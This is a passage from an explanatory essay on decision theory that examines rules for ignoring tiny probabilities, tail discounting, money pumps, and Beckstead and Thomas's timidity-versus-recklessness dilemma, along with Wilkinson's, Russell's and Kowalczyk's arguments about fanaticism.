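B pays $90 more than A in one case and the same in the others. The chance of $100 is 1 per cent in A and 2 per cent in B, so the rule excludes that outcome from both. A then becomes a 50-in-99 chance of $10, worth $5.05, and B a 49-in-98 chance of $10, worth $5. The rule therefore favours A, the worse gamble, and a tie-break can't correct this because the two values aren't tied. Beckstead and Thomas note that a tie-break also fails when one option is only almost dominant. If the ticket for the $1 million prize cost a cent, someone using Buffon's cutoff would have to turn it down.

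Some of these problems arise because the rule treats slightly different outcomes as separate. Beckstead and Thomas ask whether ten years of happy life is one outcome or a great many, one for each way the years might go. If the devil offers a 1-in-2 chance of ten such years, someone who counts them as one outcome should accept, but someone who counts them as many outcomes should be indifferent.

One possible fix is to group outcomes by their value, counting two as different only if the person choosing prefers one to the other. All the equally good ways of spending ten years then become a single outcome. But few lives are exactly equally good, and Kosonen notes that extinction on 15 February and extinction on 16 February would be two outcomes, because their values differ slightly. If the risk of extinction is 1 in 100 per century, the risk on any one day is about 1 in 3.6 million, so someone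 who grouped outcomes this way and used Buffon's or Condorcet's cutoff would ignore extinction altogether. Boris and Doris would still get opposite answers, because 99 deaths are less bad than 101.

### Ignoring improbable states of the world

State discounting applies the cutoff to states of the world, which are ways things might turn out that don't depend on what a person chooses, such as the number that comes up in a draw. The person assumes that no state with a probability below the cutoff will happen, compares the options' expected utilities in the remaining states, and breaks ties by ordinary expected utility. With gambles A and B, she ignores both 1 per cent cases, which leaves the gambles equal, and the tie-break correctly picks B. The No Difference Argument relies on this kind of discounting, since it ignores the state in which the donor's gift decides what happens.

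States are as easy to subdivide as outcomes, so Kosonen again considers grouping them by value. Two states count as one if each option has equally good results in both. But the groups now depend on which options the person is comparing. Suppose a machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and someone who ignores probabilities below 2 per cent has three offers.

| Number picked | 1 | 2 | 3 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
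| Offer X | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Offer Y | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Offer Z | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

When she compares X with Y, numbers 1 and 2 form one state with a 2 per cent chance. This just reaches her cutoff, so she values X at $20 and prefers it to Y. When she compares Y with Z, number 1 is a separate state with a 1 per cent chance. She ignores it and prefers Y's $10 to Z's $1. When she compares Z with X, numbers 1 and 2 are separate states with a 1 per cent chance each. She ignores both, which leaves X worth nothing, and prefers Z's $1. She therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, so whichever offer she accepts, she would rather have another.

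She could avoid the cycle by dividing up the states once, based on all three offers. Numbers 1 and 2 are then separate states, so she ignores both, and Y is best. But if someone withdraws Z, which she wasn't going to choose, numbers 1 and 2 merge into one state and she switches from Y to X.

Alternatively, the decision-maker could compare each offer separately with doing nothing, so that the other offers can't affect the groups. Kosonen shows that this brings back the mistake about gambles A and B. In the one case where they differ, B pays $100 and A pays $10. The decision-maker ignores that case when evaluating B, because $100 is improbable, but includes it when evaluating A.

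The two methods that gave the right answer about A and B, comparing offers in pairs or all at once, did so only because a single draw decided both gambles. In another of Kosonen's examples, a separate coin decides each gamble and pays $100 if it lands on its edge. All the prizes have the same probabilities as before, but both methods now put A first.

### Trimming the best and worst outcomes

Beckstead and Thomas's own proposal, tail discounting, applies the cutoff to an option's worst and best outcomes. You arrange the outcomes from worst to best, remove an amount of probability equal to the cutoff from each end, and take the expected value of the rest. The removed outcomes matter only for breaking ties. The next table shows the effect on gambles A and B with a cutoff of 3 per cent.

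| Prize | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 49% | 46% | 49% | 46% |
| $10 | 50% | 48% | 49% | 48% |
| $100 | 1% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

The remaining probabilities add up to 94 per cent, so each gamble is worth 0.48 × $10 ÷ 0.94, or about $5.11. B wins the tie because it has the higher ordinary expected value, $6.90 against $6.

Dividing the outcomes more finely has almost no effect on what this rule removes, because it ranks outcomes by value and similar ones stay together. With 20,000 tickets, Buffon's cutoff removes the two best prizes and the two worst. For the random length of extra life, a 3 per cent cutoff removes the shortest and longest 3 per cent of possible lengths, and the rest average half a year. For both Boris and Doris, the rule removes 0.3 percentage points from a 0.4 per cent chance of disaster. That leaves about a 0.1 per cent chance of killing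 civilians in each calculation, so the rule gives them the same answer.

Pruss reaches a similar rule by rounding probabilities close to zero down to zero and those close to one up to one, then calculating an option's value from the chance of getting at least each level of utility. He finds that this is equivalent to trimming the utilities at the top and bottom, and warns that the method doesn't work well without the rounding up.

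Tail discounting gives little reason to dismiss extinction. Extinction is in the worst tail only if the chance of something at least that bad is below the cutoff. Suppose the risk is 1 in 100 per century and an earlier extinction is worse than a later one. Under Buffon's cutoff, the worst tail then covers roughly the first year. The chance of extinction within thirty years is about 3 in 1,000, and the chance of a better outcome is far higher. An extinction in any particular hour of the thirtieth year is therefore not extreme, so it counts. Kosonen agrees that tail discounting does not ignore near-term extinction.

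Under tail discounting, even the asteroid's 1 in 15 billion chance counts, because it adds to the probability of an outcome that isn't extreme. Kosonen points out that, for the same reason, someone should accept the mugger's offer if she already has a reasonable chance of an outcome as good as a thousand quadrillion happy days, perhaps because she believes in heaven. But a future with 10²⁴ lives gets no weight if the chance of a future at least that good is below the cutoff, so tail discounting may lower the value at stake.

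### Paying for something that was free

The drawback of tail discounting appears when someone makes several choices in a row. Tail discounting violates independence, an axiom of expected utility theory. Independence requires that if one gamble is better than another, a 2 per cent chance of the better one is also better than a 2 per cent chance of the other, provided the remaining 98 per cent leads to the same outcome in both cases.

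In Kosonen's example, the cutoff is 1 per cent. Getting nothing is better than a coin toss that wins $1 or loses $1 million. Now suppose each of these options is put in a package where it has a 2 per cent chance of applying, and the package otherwise pays $1. The safe package gives a 98 per cent chance of $1 and a 2 per cent chance of nothing. The risky package gives a 99 per cent chance of $1 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million. The rule ignores the best 1 per cent and the worst 1 per cent of outcomes, by probability. This removes the entire loss from the risky package, which is then worth $1, but only half the chance of nothing from the safe package, which is then worth about 99 cents. Someone who uses the rule would therefore choose the risky package, even if the loss were $1 billion.

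A trader can exploit her in what Kosonen calls the Independence Money Pump:

1. She starts with the risky package, which will pay $1 with a 98 per cent chance and otherwise make her face the coin toss.
2. She knows that if she has to face the toss, the trader will offer to cancel it for free, and that she will accept. Keeping her package therefore amounts to having the safe one, which she values at about 99 cents.
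3. The trader offers to replace her package now, for half a cent, with a risky package that doesn't include the offer to cancel. This is worth 99.5 cents to her, so she pays.

She could have kept the risky package for free by refusing both offers. Instead she has paid half a cent to make sure she can't get out of a toss that could lose her $1 million. Someone who maximised expected value would value the risky package at about minus $9,999 and would gladly wait for the chance to cancel it.

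She could also avoid paying by resolving at the start to refuse the cancellation and sticking to that plan. But in 2 per cent of cases, she would then accept an even chance of losing $1 million when she could have avoided the risk. A defender might call this reasonable as part of the best available plan, but Kosonen thinks it is more than even a resolute person could reasonably do, because the loss could be as large as you like and almost certain to follow from refusing.

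Ignoring all future offers would protect her against this trader but not against one who ran the scheme in reverse. Measuring gains and losses from what she already has would stop the trade if she starts with the risky package, but not if the trader has to offer it to her first. People who maximise expected utility can be exploited too. Kosonen notes that anyone with unbounded utilities is open to another kind of money pump, because they violate versions of independence that cover infinitely many gambles.

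### Risks that look the same below the cutoff

Barrington has three more objections, which apply even when everyone agrees on how to describe a risk. Someone who ignores a state doesn't care how small its probability is or how bad its outcome would be, and he won't accept any bet on it because he treats it as impossible. An engineer who used Buffon's cutoff would be indifferent between a 1-in-20,000 and a 1-in-20-million chance of a reactor meltdown, and between equally unlikely meltdowns that would kill ten people or a million. He wouldn't pay a cent for insurance that paid a billion dollars after a meltdown. A tie-break would make him choose the safer of two otherwise identical reactors, but not if the safer one cost a dollar more.

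These objections matter for official rules that use a numerical de minimis cutoff. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue against such rules in *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020), which Kosonen cites on the conflict with dominance. Suppose that a regulator ignores any annual risk of death below one in a million. Without a tie-break, the regulator has no reason to prefer a factory that poses a risk of one in 10 million to one that poses a risk of nine in 10 million, even if they cost the same. Whether a risk falls below the cutoff also depends on whether the regulator considers each person separately or the whole group. If 10,000 people live near the more dangerous factory and their risks are independent, each person's risk is below the cutoff, but the chance that at least one of them will die in a given year is about 1 in 110.

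In *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016), a reply to Smith's defence of ignoring small probabilities, Isaacs raises a problem about choices made over time. A cutoff creates this kind of problem whenever small risks add up, as they do for the driver who decides mile by mile whether to wear her seat belt. Smith and Monton reply that people should evaluate relevantly similar choices together.

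### Fixing the description in advance

The best defence of cutoffs builds on this answer. In its simplest form, people state in advance what the cutoff applies to, such as the total chance of extinction from all causes over the coming century. A risk of 1 in 100 then passes Buffon's cutoff, and nobody can get it under the cutoff by dividing it into smaller risks. But the choice of period needs as much defence as the number, because a cutoff of 1 in 10,000 per century is about as strict as one in a million per year. For Boris and Doris, the agreed description would have to be broad, such as "civilians die", which would put a test that might kill one person in the same category as one that might kill a million.

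Applying the cutoff to a whole plan of action avoids some of this, because the plan determines how long the risk lasts. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* recommends this for seat belts. It also prevents the opposite mistake, in which someone accepts a reckless gamble one step at a time. In one of Kosonen's examples, a gambler whose cutoff is just under 1 in 100 risks a cent for a 1-in-100 chance of $10. If she wins, she risks the $10 for a 1-in-100 chance of $10,000, and if she wins again, she risks the $10,000 for a 1-in-100 chance of $10 million. Each bet looks excellent, and its chance of winning is above her cutoff. But together the bets give her a one-in-a-million chance of $10 million and leave her almost certain to win nothing, which she would have refused if she had considered the whole plan at the start.

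The difficulty is deciding where a plan ends. A plan to watch for large asteroids over the next century guards against a 1-in-15-billion chance of extinction, far below Buffon's cutoff. If the plan is to keep watching for the billion years the Earth may stay habitable, the chance is about 1 in 1,500, which is above the cutoff.

Evaluating similar choices together as one plan also raises the question of whose choices to include. A reader of *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts the reasoning for seat belts, since a driver who talks herself out of wearing one today could use the same argument tomorrow. He doubts that the reasoning extends to humanity's strategy on existential risk, over which one person has much less influence. Kosonen points out that evaluating similar choices together doesn't answer the Independence Money Pump either. The trader needs only one sequence of offers, and a victim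 who keeps to her original plan may have to accept the million-dollar coin toss.

Lotteries in which every outcome is improbable remain a problem for cutoffs. In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, Cibinel (2023) argues that some of these lotteries contain no outcome that anyone should ignore, so a person with a cutoff needs a way to distinguish them from cases where she may ignore an outcome. Cibinel argues that any way of doing this leads either to cyclic preferences, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, or to verdicts as fanatical as the ones the cutoff was supposed to prevent, where a sure good is sacrificed for a minute chance of an enormous one.

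*Some thoughts on fanaticism* proposes combining improbable outcomes until their total probability reaches the cutoff, which is one in a million in its example. This procedure can bring back fanatical verdicts. Suppose you can choose between one unit of value for certain and a gamble with a 1-in-1.5-million chance of ten million units and an equal chance of one unit. Combining the two prizes gives a chance of about 1.3 in a million of winning five million units on average. This is worth nearly seven units, so the gamble beats the sure thing, entirely because of the ten-million-unit prize, whose own probability is below the cutoff.

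The essay therefore combines only outcomes of similar size, such as those within a factor of ten of each other. But there can still be more than one way to group them. Suppose there are prizes of 1, 8 and 64 units, each with a chance of 0.6 in a million. You can combine 8 with either of the others, but 1 and 64 are too far apart. Combining 1 and 8 means ignoring the prize of 64, and the average is 4.5 units. Combining 8 and 64 means ignoring the prize of 1, and the average is 36 units, which makes the gamble worth eight times as much.

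The essay concedes that its procedure fails for a lottery with two million equally likely prizes, each a hundred times larger than the one before. Each prize's probability is below the cutoff, and no two prizes are close enough in size to combine, so the procedure would ignore them all. The essay asks whether any other theory can do better. Expected value hardly does, since 99 per cent of the total comes from a single prize with a 1-in-2-million chance. Tail discounting with the same cutoff removes the two largest prizes, but nearly all the remaining value comes from the third largest, which is just as unlikely.

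## The cost of having a cutoff and the cost of having none

A better formula might repair some of these faults, but Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for ranking risky options has at least one of three unattractive features, whether or not it includes a cutoff.

### Fifty thousand trades

In their story, you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. You accept, since a 1-in-1,000 risk seems small compared with ten times as much life. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², or about 0.998, and keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After an hour you have made 50,000 trades, and you die that night.

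| Trades made | Years on the ticket | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | About 1 in 2 |
| 9,206 | 10⁹²⁰⁶ | Just under 1 in 10,000 |
| 35,215 | 10³⁵²¹⁵ | Just under 1 in 2 quadrillion |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | About 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

Every trade looks like an improvement, yet the last ticket looks far worse than the first. A cutoff ends the trading, but very late. Someone who uses Buffon's cutoff and otherwise maximises expected years makes 9,205 trades before she refuses one, and by then she has a 99.99 per cent chance of dying tonight. With Monton's cutoff, she makes 35,214 trades before she refuses one.

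She would also struggle to explain what was wrong with the trade she refused, since it offered the same terms as the one before. In similar puzzles about trading the length of a life against its quality, someone could argue that a real gap separates a good life from a barely tolerable one. But Beckstead and Thomas point out that probability has a well-understood structure, with "no natural threshold between 'high' and 'low' probability".

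### The three features

Beckstead and Thomas define the features as follows:

- A theory is timid if, for some payoff, no increase in its size can make up for a slight fall in its probability, however strictly we define "slight".
- A theory is reckless if any sure payoff, however good, is worse than an arbitrarily small chance of some sufficiently large finite payoff.
- A theory is non-transitive if it ranks some option A above B, and B above C, but doesn't rank A above C.

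The proof that every theory has at least one of them follows the devil's trades:

1. Suppose a theory isn't timid. Then on some definition of "slight", such as 0.1 per cent, a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight fall in its probability.
2. Start with any sure payoff. Some larger payoff with a probability of 0.999 is better, some still larger payoff with a probability of 0.999² is better than that, and so on.
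3. A finite number of such steps leads to any probability above zero. It takes 13,809 to reach one in a million, with the last step slightly shorter than the rest.
4. If the theory is transitive, the last option is better than the first. Some payoff with a one-in-a-million chance is therefore better than the sure payoff. Since this works for any sure payoff and any probability, the theory is reckless.

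Beckstead and Thomas require that every probability count as close to all those sufficiently near it, both above and below. This prevents anyone from blocking the third step by defining "slight" so that the steps shrink as they approach some level and never get past it. Once the steps are near enough to that level, one slight step reaches it and another goes below it.

The same argument applies to harms, which matter more for catastrophes. Someone who is reckless about harms would accept many years of certain suffering to avoid a minute chance of vastly more. Someone who is timid would refuse to make the suffering far shorter if that also made it slightly more likely. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity even harder to accept for harms, because it normally requires a limit to how bad things can get, yet each further year of misery doesn't seem any less bad than the last.

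### Where a timid view draws the line

Anyone who wants to be neither reckless nor non-transitive must be timid: at some point they must refuse a tiny reduction in the probability of a good outcome, however much better that outcome would become. With a cutoff, this happens at a fixed probability. A view on which value has an upper limit is also timid, but the point at which it refuses is not a fixed probability.

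Suppose a dying woman maximises expected value and values n extra years of life at n/(n + 1,000). The value approaches 1 as n grows, and a thousand years are worth half that limit.

| Trades made | Years on the ticket | Value if it works | Chance that it works | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.9901 | 0.9950 | 0.9852 |
| 6 | 1 million | 0.9990 | 0.9940 | 0.9930 |
| 7 | 10 million | 0.9999 | 0.9930 | 0.9929 |

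She stops after six trades, with a 99.4 per cent chance of a million years. The devil can't persuade her to make a seventh by offering more years, because even the greatest possible value, at the slightly lower probability, would be worth less than the ticket she has. If God's ticket had only a one-in-a-million chance of working, she would still stop after six trades, since the lower chance would reduce the value of both options in each trade by the same proportion. If it took a billion years instead of a thousand to reach half the limit, she would stop after 12. The stopping point depends on the size of the payoff, so someone can reject recklessness without believing that any particular probability is too small to count.

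Her view also protects her from Bostrom's mugger. If she thinks the chance that he will keep his promise is one in 10 quadrillion, any reward he promises has an expected value to her of at most 10⁻¹⁶, while one extra day of life is worth about 3 × 10⁻⁶.

Someone who maximises expected value is reckless if value has no upper limit and timid if it has one. Without a limit, for any sure payoff and any probability p, some other payoff is more than 1/p times as good, so a chance p of getting it is better than the sure payoff. With a limit, some payoffs are so close to it that no better payoff can make up for a slightly lower chance of success.

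Many economists would put the limit on utility instead, so that the value of an outcome could keep growing while its utility levelled off, and they would describe this as risk aversion. But ordinary risk aversion doesn't guarantee a limit. Suppose saving 9 people has a utility of 1, saving 99 has a utility of 2, saving 999 has a utility of 3, and so on. Each further unit takes about ten times as many people, which is very risk-averse, but utility can still grow without limit. A one-in-a-million chance of saving a number of people written with two million nines still has twice the expected utility of saving 9 for certain.

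Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, which allows a person to square the probabilities, doesn't avoid recklessness either. In this theory, a chance p of a payoff with utility u, and otherwise nothing, is worth r(p) × u, where the function r expresses the person's attitude to risk. If r gives some weight to every positive probability, a large enough u makes up for any small probability. Only a ceiling on u prevents this, and the ceiling has to be defended as a claim about how good things can get, since r already covers caution. Setting r to zero for small probabilities would also avoid recklessness, but it brings back a cutoff.

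### The price of timidity

A timid theory might rank a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people at least as high as a 9.9 per cent chance of saving any number, however large. Even a slightly lower chance of saving 1,000 people is a serious loss, so this ranking may sound tolerable. Beckstead and Thomas divide the loss into a thousand pieces to show what it involves. They imagine a raffle with a 10 per cent chance of setting off a mechanism that saves lives. Each improved version of the mechanism usually saves ten times as many people, but 1 per cent of the time it fails and saves one person fewer than the previous version would have.

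| Version | Ticket drawn, mechanism works (9.9%) | Ticket drawn, mechanism fails (0.1%) | Ticket not drawn (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 999 | 0 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 998 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰³ | 0 | 0 |

Each version seems clearly better than the last, so by transitivity version 1,000, which has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people, is better than the original. Someone who denies this has to reject at least one of the thousand improvements. Suppose she values saving n people at n/(n + 10), which makes her timid in this way. She accepts the first five improvements and refuses the sixth. The sixth would save 900 million more people if the mechanism worked, but one fewer (994 instead of 995) if it failed. She refuses it because she gives more weight to that one person, even though the mechanism is 99 times as likely to work as to fail.

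Timidity also makes the right choice depend on things that the choice can't affect. If value has an upper limit and wonderful civilisations in distant galaxies have already brought the universe close to that limit, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add almost no value. Beckstead and Thomas show that every timid theory has a similar problem. They compare three prospects for creating lives, where N is a trillion times n and the probability p is more than a trillion times q.

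| Prospect | Probability p | Probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | n lives | 0 | 0 |
| B | n lives | n lives | 0 |
| C | n + N lives | 0 | 0 |

B gives n lives with probability p + q, and C gives far more lives with the very slightly lower probability p. On a timid theory, C is no better than B in some cases like this. Now suppose that the n lives with probability p are in another galaxy, and that nothing we do affects whether they exist. Prospect A is what happens if we do nothing. B adds n lives here with the tiny probability q, and C adds a much larger number of lives, N, here with probability p. C therefore offers a trillion times as many lives as B with more than a trillion times the probability, and the timid theory still doesn't rank it above B.

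Views with an upper limit on value have further difficulties. Suppose 10¹⁰ years of happiness come very close to the limit, and you must choose between two coin tosses. One gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The extra years add so little value that the extra second of misery can outweigh them, even though heads and tails are equally likely.

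Such views can also favour long shots, which is awkward for people who adopted them to avoid doing so. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, life in a utopia is excellent, and its histories record an equally happy past. According to unlikely conspiracy theories, earlier generations invented those records to hide a terrible past. The utopians can choose a modest benefit for everyone alive, which arrives only if the records are true, or the same benefit for a few people, which arrives only if the records are false. If the records are true, the world is already close to the limit, so benefiting everyone adds almost nothing. The second option may therefore count as better on these views, even though the records are almost certainly accurate.

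Tail discounting, which ignores the most extreme outcomes at either end, gives sensible answers to the coin tosses because a probability of one half is far from the cutoff. But near the cutoff, it is timid about every payoff. If the chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is a trillionth of a per cent below the cutoff, it is no better than a chance two trillionths of a per cent higher of creating a single life.

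### The price of recklessness

Beckstead and Thomas admit that recklessness may look worse than it is, because nobody can picture such large payoffs and a stranger who offers one in real life is probably lying. So they look for objections that don't depend on a gut reaction to tiny probabilities.

Their first objection uses a game like the St. Petersburg game. A reckless person prefers a 1-in-2 chance of some large enough prize to saving one life for certain. If she maximises expected lives, a prize of 3 lives is large enough. She also prefers a 1-in-4 chance of saving 13 lives to saving 3 for certain, and a 1-in-8 chance of saving 105 to saving 13 for certain. The list never ends, because for a reckless person there is always a large enough next prize. A single gamble can combine all these prizes, with a 1-in-2 chance of saving 3 people, a 1-in-4 chance of saving 13, a 1-in-8 chance of saving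 105 and so on. This gamble is at least as good as the 1-in-8 chance of saving 105 people alone, which is better than saving 13 for certain. In the same way, the gamble is better than getting any other prize in it for certain.

Suppose that two of these gambles are about to take place independently. However the second turns out, a reckless person would rather have the first, still unplayed, than that result. But she can't think the first gamble is better than the second, because the two are identical. If she accepts transitivity, she must therefore deny one of two principles. One is that an option is better than a gamble if it is better than every possible outcome of that gamble. The other is a basic form of dominance, on which an option that turns out at least as well as another in every case is at least as good. The timid theories that Beckstead and Thomas examine conflict with neither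 principle.

Their second objection concerns infinite payoffs. A reckless person would give up any number of guaranteed happy years for a one-in-a-trillion chance of some larger finite number. An infinite number would be better still, so she would also give them up for the same chance of living happily for ever. The same reasoning applies to any probability above zero, so she prefers even the slightest chance of an infinite payoff to any guaranteed finite one. On slightly stronger assumptions, she would also give up any finite good to make an infinite payoff very slightly more likely.

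Giving priority to any chance of infinite value might change fewer decisions in practice than one would expect. If an infinite payoff is possible, a flourishing civilisation in the far future is probably best placed to find it, so supporters of this view have reason to protect humanity, as everyone else does. But their reasons would change. The main reason not to smoke would be to live long enough for someone to discover a way to give you infinite value, and the misery of lung cancer would be a minor consideration. Beckstead and Thomas also imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are nearly sure that infinite value is impossible. They can build a finite utopia or keep searching for infinite value. If they hold this view, they will probably spend almost everything on the search for as long as any doubt remains.

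Someone who thinks timidity is correct but isn't certain may find it hard to avoid recklessness. Suppose she ranks options by expected utility, and each moral theory she takes seriously does the same. Suppose also that she prefers one option to another whenever some of those theories rank it higher and none ranks it lower. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi then implies that her utility function must be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions. If one of those functions has no ceiling, the sum has none either, however small that function's weight, so her preferences are reckless. She could avoid this by following only the theory she finds most likely, but she would then ignore the others even when they mattered most. Beckstead and Thomas think this result may count against using expected utility to handle moral uncertainty.

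### Wilkinson's arguments for fanaticism

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) concludes that recklessness, which it calls fanaticism, is the better choice. Wilkinson considers a donor who can give $2,000 either to a bednet charity, which will certainly prevent one death, or to research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that should be everywhere in the far future. The research has perhaps a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives that would not exist without her gift. Wilkinson accepts that the research is the better option, however small the chance.

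He distrusts the intuition that this is absurd, because people misjudge small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-1,000,000 chance. In another study, many people thought an operation with a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These mistakes are a good reason to be cautious about such intuitions, but they don't show that a correct intuition would favour the research.

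Wilkinson also doesn't accept Nicholas Smith's argument from the limits of precision. Wilkinson objects that if the norm of ignoring outcomes of probability zero needs a margin of error, so does the norm of ignoring outcomes below that margin. We could then ignore outcomes up to twice the margin, then three times, and eventually all outcomes. This objection works only if the same margin applies to every decision, which Smith doesn't propose.

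Wilkinson's first positive argument resembles the devil's trades. Its premises are transitivity and what he calls Minimal Trade-Offs, the claim that there is some fixed, slight proportional fall in probability that a large enough increase in value can always make up for. He admits that his opponents may reject Minimal Trade-Offs. His other arguments are meant to make rejecting it harder to defend, and they assume that the value of an outcome is the total value of all the lives in it.

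One of them relies on Scale Independence. If one gamble is at least as good as another, it must remain so when the value of every outcome in both is multiplied by the same positive number. Suppose someone denies fanaticism because she thinks that a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number of people is no better than saving 100 for certain. Wilkinson asks how that chance compares with smaller certain benefits, and either answer causes trouble:

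- She may think that a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten billion people is better than saving one for certain. Multiplying everything by 100, she should prefer a one-in-a-million chance of saving a trillion people to saving 100. She has already denied this, so she violates Scale Independence.
- She may think that no payoff with a one-in-a-million chance is better than any certain benefit, however trivial. Then somewhere between one in a million and certainty there are two probabilities, as close together as we like, where even a vast payoff with the lower one is no better than a trivial payoff with the higher one.

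Views with an upper limit give the first answer, and views with a cutoff give the second. The first answer isn't very troubling for someone who doubts that a trillion lives are a trillion times as good as one, since she rejects the assumption about total value that makes Scale Independence plausible. The second is harder to dismiss, because it follows from the cutoff itself.

Wilkinson's last argument, the Indology Objection, concerns a civilisation that flourished in the Indus Valley in the Bronze Age. It has four steps:

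1. Adding the same fixed value to every outcome of two options shouldn't change how they compare. Otherwise, the right choice today could depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt.
2. If one option is at least as likely as another to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level, it is better. This principle is called stochastic dominance.
3. If fanaticism is false, there is a long shot that is no better than some safe option. But if we are uncertain enough, in the right way, about how much value there was in the Indus Valley, the long shot plus that unknown past is better by stochastic dominance than the safe option plus the same past. Wilkinson takes this from the work of the philosopher Christian Tarsney.
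4. Archaeologists could in principle discover exactly how much value there was. Whatever figure they found, the first step implies that the long shot would then be no better than the safe option.

An opponent of fanaticism must therefore prefer the long shot today, even though she knows she will stop preferring it whatever the archaeologists find. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

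### Russell's reply

In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) examines the Indus Valley argument and Beckstead and Thomas's argument about distant galaxies, and finds that the general principles behind each create problems for fanaticism too.

The galaxy argument relies on separability, the idea that if one option is better than another, it stays better when the same distant events are added to both. Russell shows that this conflicts with stochastic dominance if only the number of happy lives matters. In his example, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and also flips an extra coin. Gamble W creates 2, 4, 8 or more lives, depending only on how many flips the first coin takes to land heads. The results of gambles X and Y depend on both coins.

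| Gamble | Extra coin heads; first head on flip 1, 2, 3 | Extra coin tails; first head on flip 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| W | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 4, 8 |
| X | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 7, 15 |
| Y | 3, 7, 15 | 1, 1, 1 |
| X and Y together | 4, 8, 16 | 4, 8, 16 |

Gambles X and Y each have a 1-in-2 chance of creating 1 life, a 1-in-4 chance of creating 3, a 1-in-8 chance of creating 7, and so on. Gamble W has the same chances of creating 2, 4, 8, and so on, which is always one life more. By stochastic dominance, W is better than either X or Y. If X creates lives in our galaxy and Y in a distant one, then by separability, replacing X with W is an improvement, and replacing Y with a second copy of W is a further improvement. But the two copies of W together create exactly as many lives as X and Y together in every case, so the replacements have improved nothing.

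Beckstead and Thomas had already allowed that separability might have exceptions. Russell agrees that a version limited to gambles with finitely many outcomes is consistent and still supports their conclusion, but he asks why anyone should believe the limited version if the reason for it also supports the version that fails. Russell's question weakens the argument, but the galaxy example remains just as strange, because it has only three possible cases and involves nothing infinite.

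Russell's criticism of Wilkinson is more damaging. The Indus Valley argument assumes that if one option would be no better than another whatever you learned, it is no better now. Russell proves that this principle, together with stochastic dominance, implies that fanaticism is false. A fanatic has to accept that an endless gamble can be better than each of its prizes. If two such gambles are played independently and the second has slightly better prizes, the second is better by stochastic dominance. But once you learn how the second turned out, you have an ordinary prize, which is no better than the first gamble before it is played. You know this in advance, so by the principle the second gamble is no better now. Wilkinson's premises therefore contradict each other, and fanatics also face the inconsistency he attributes to his opponents.

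Russell can rebuild the argument with a weaker premise that covers only finitely many possible discoveries. Combined with some further assumptions, including Wilkinson's first step, this premise implies that we must be fanatical about gains or about losses. He illustrates this with a utility function that gives n happy lives a utility of −2⁻ⁿ. Utility rises from −1 towards zero without reaching it, so no gain is large enough to make a very unlikely gamble worthwhile. But if the function is extended to unhappy lives while keeping the first step, utility falls without limit as their number grows. A one-in-a-trillion chance of creating 50 unhappy lives is then worse than creating 10 for certain, with an expected utility of about −1,127 compared with −1,024. A person with this utility function could therefore reject a mugger's improbable promises, however large, and still give in to his improbable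 threats.

Russell considers every consistent view strange and doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true. The options he leaves open include an upper limit on utility, a less orthodox theory of risk, and the view that many gambles can't be compared.

### An argument from each person's chances

Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* gives a later argument that does not involve distant galaxies or ancient history. A volcano threatens two islands, and there is only one rescue boat. One person is on the small island, which the captain can certainly reach. Four people are on the large island, which she has a 1-in-3 chance of reaching. Suppose nobody knows who is on which island, and each of the five is equally likely to be the one on the small island. If the captain heads for the small island, each person has a 1-in-5 chance of survival, or 3 in 15. If she heads for the large island, each person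 has a 4-in-5 chance of being there and, if there, a 1-in-3 chance of being rescued, for an overall chance of 4 in 15. Everyone has a better chance if she heads for the large island, so that is the better choice.

Kowalczyk then argues that it makes no difference who is on which island. Saving one group is as good as saving another of the same size, and two options are equally good if their outcomes are equally good in every case. By transitivity, the large island is still the better choice when the captain knows where everyone is. The argument works for any numbers, as long as heading for the large island saves more people in expectation. Suppose 1,000 people are on the small island and she has a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching the large one. She should still try for the large one if more than a trillion people are there.

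This is a serious problem for cutoffs. Each person's chance of survival is about one in a billion whichever way the boat goes, and nothing else distinguishes the two options for any of them. Even someone who gives such chances only tie-breaking weight should therefore agree that heading for the large island is better for each person. To defend the cutoff, she must either claim that the option that is worse for every person is better overall or reject one of the other premises, which look harmless when the number of people is finite. Kowalczyk acknowledges that arguments of this kind face difficulties when the number of possible people is infinite.

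### Giving up transitivity

Someone who rejects transitivity can accept each of the devil's trades and still prefer God's ticket to the last one. That fits most people's reactions to the story, but it doesn't help her choose. If the devil puts all 50,001 tickets on the table, she will prefer some other ticket to whichever one she picks. If she already has the last ticket, she should be willing to pay a small fee to swap it for God's. The devil can then start the trades again and collect another fee at the end. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to reject transitivity, though they think their paradox could reasonably make someone more confident in rejecting it.

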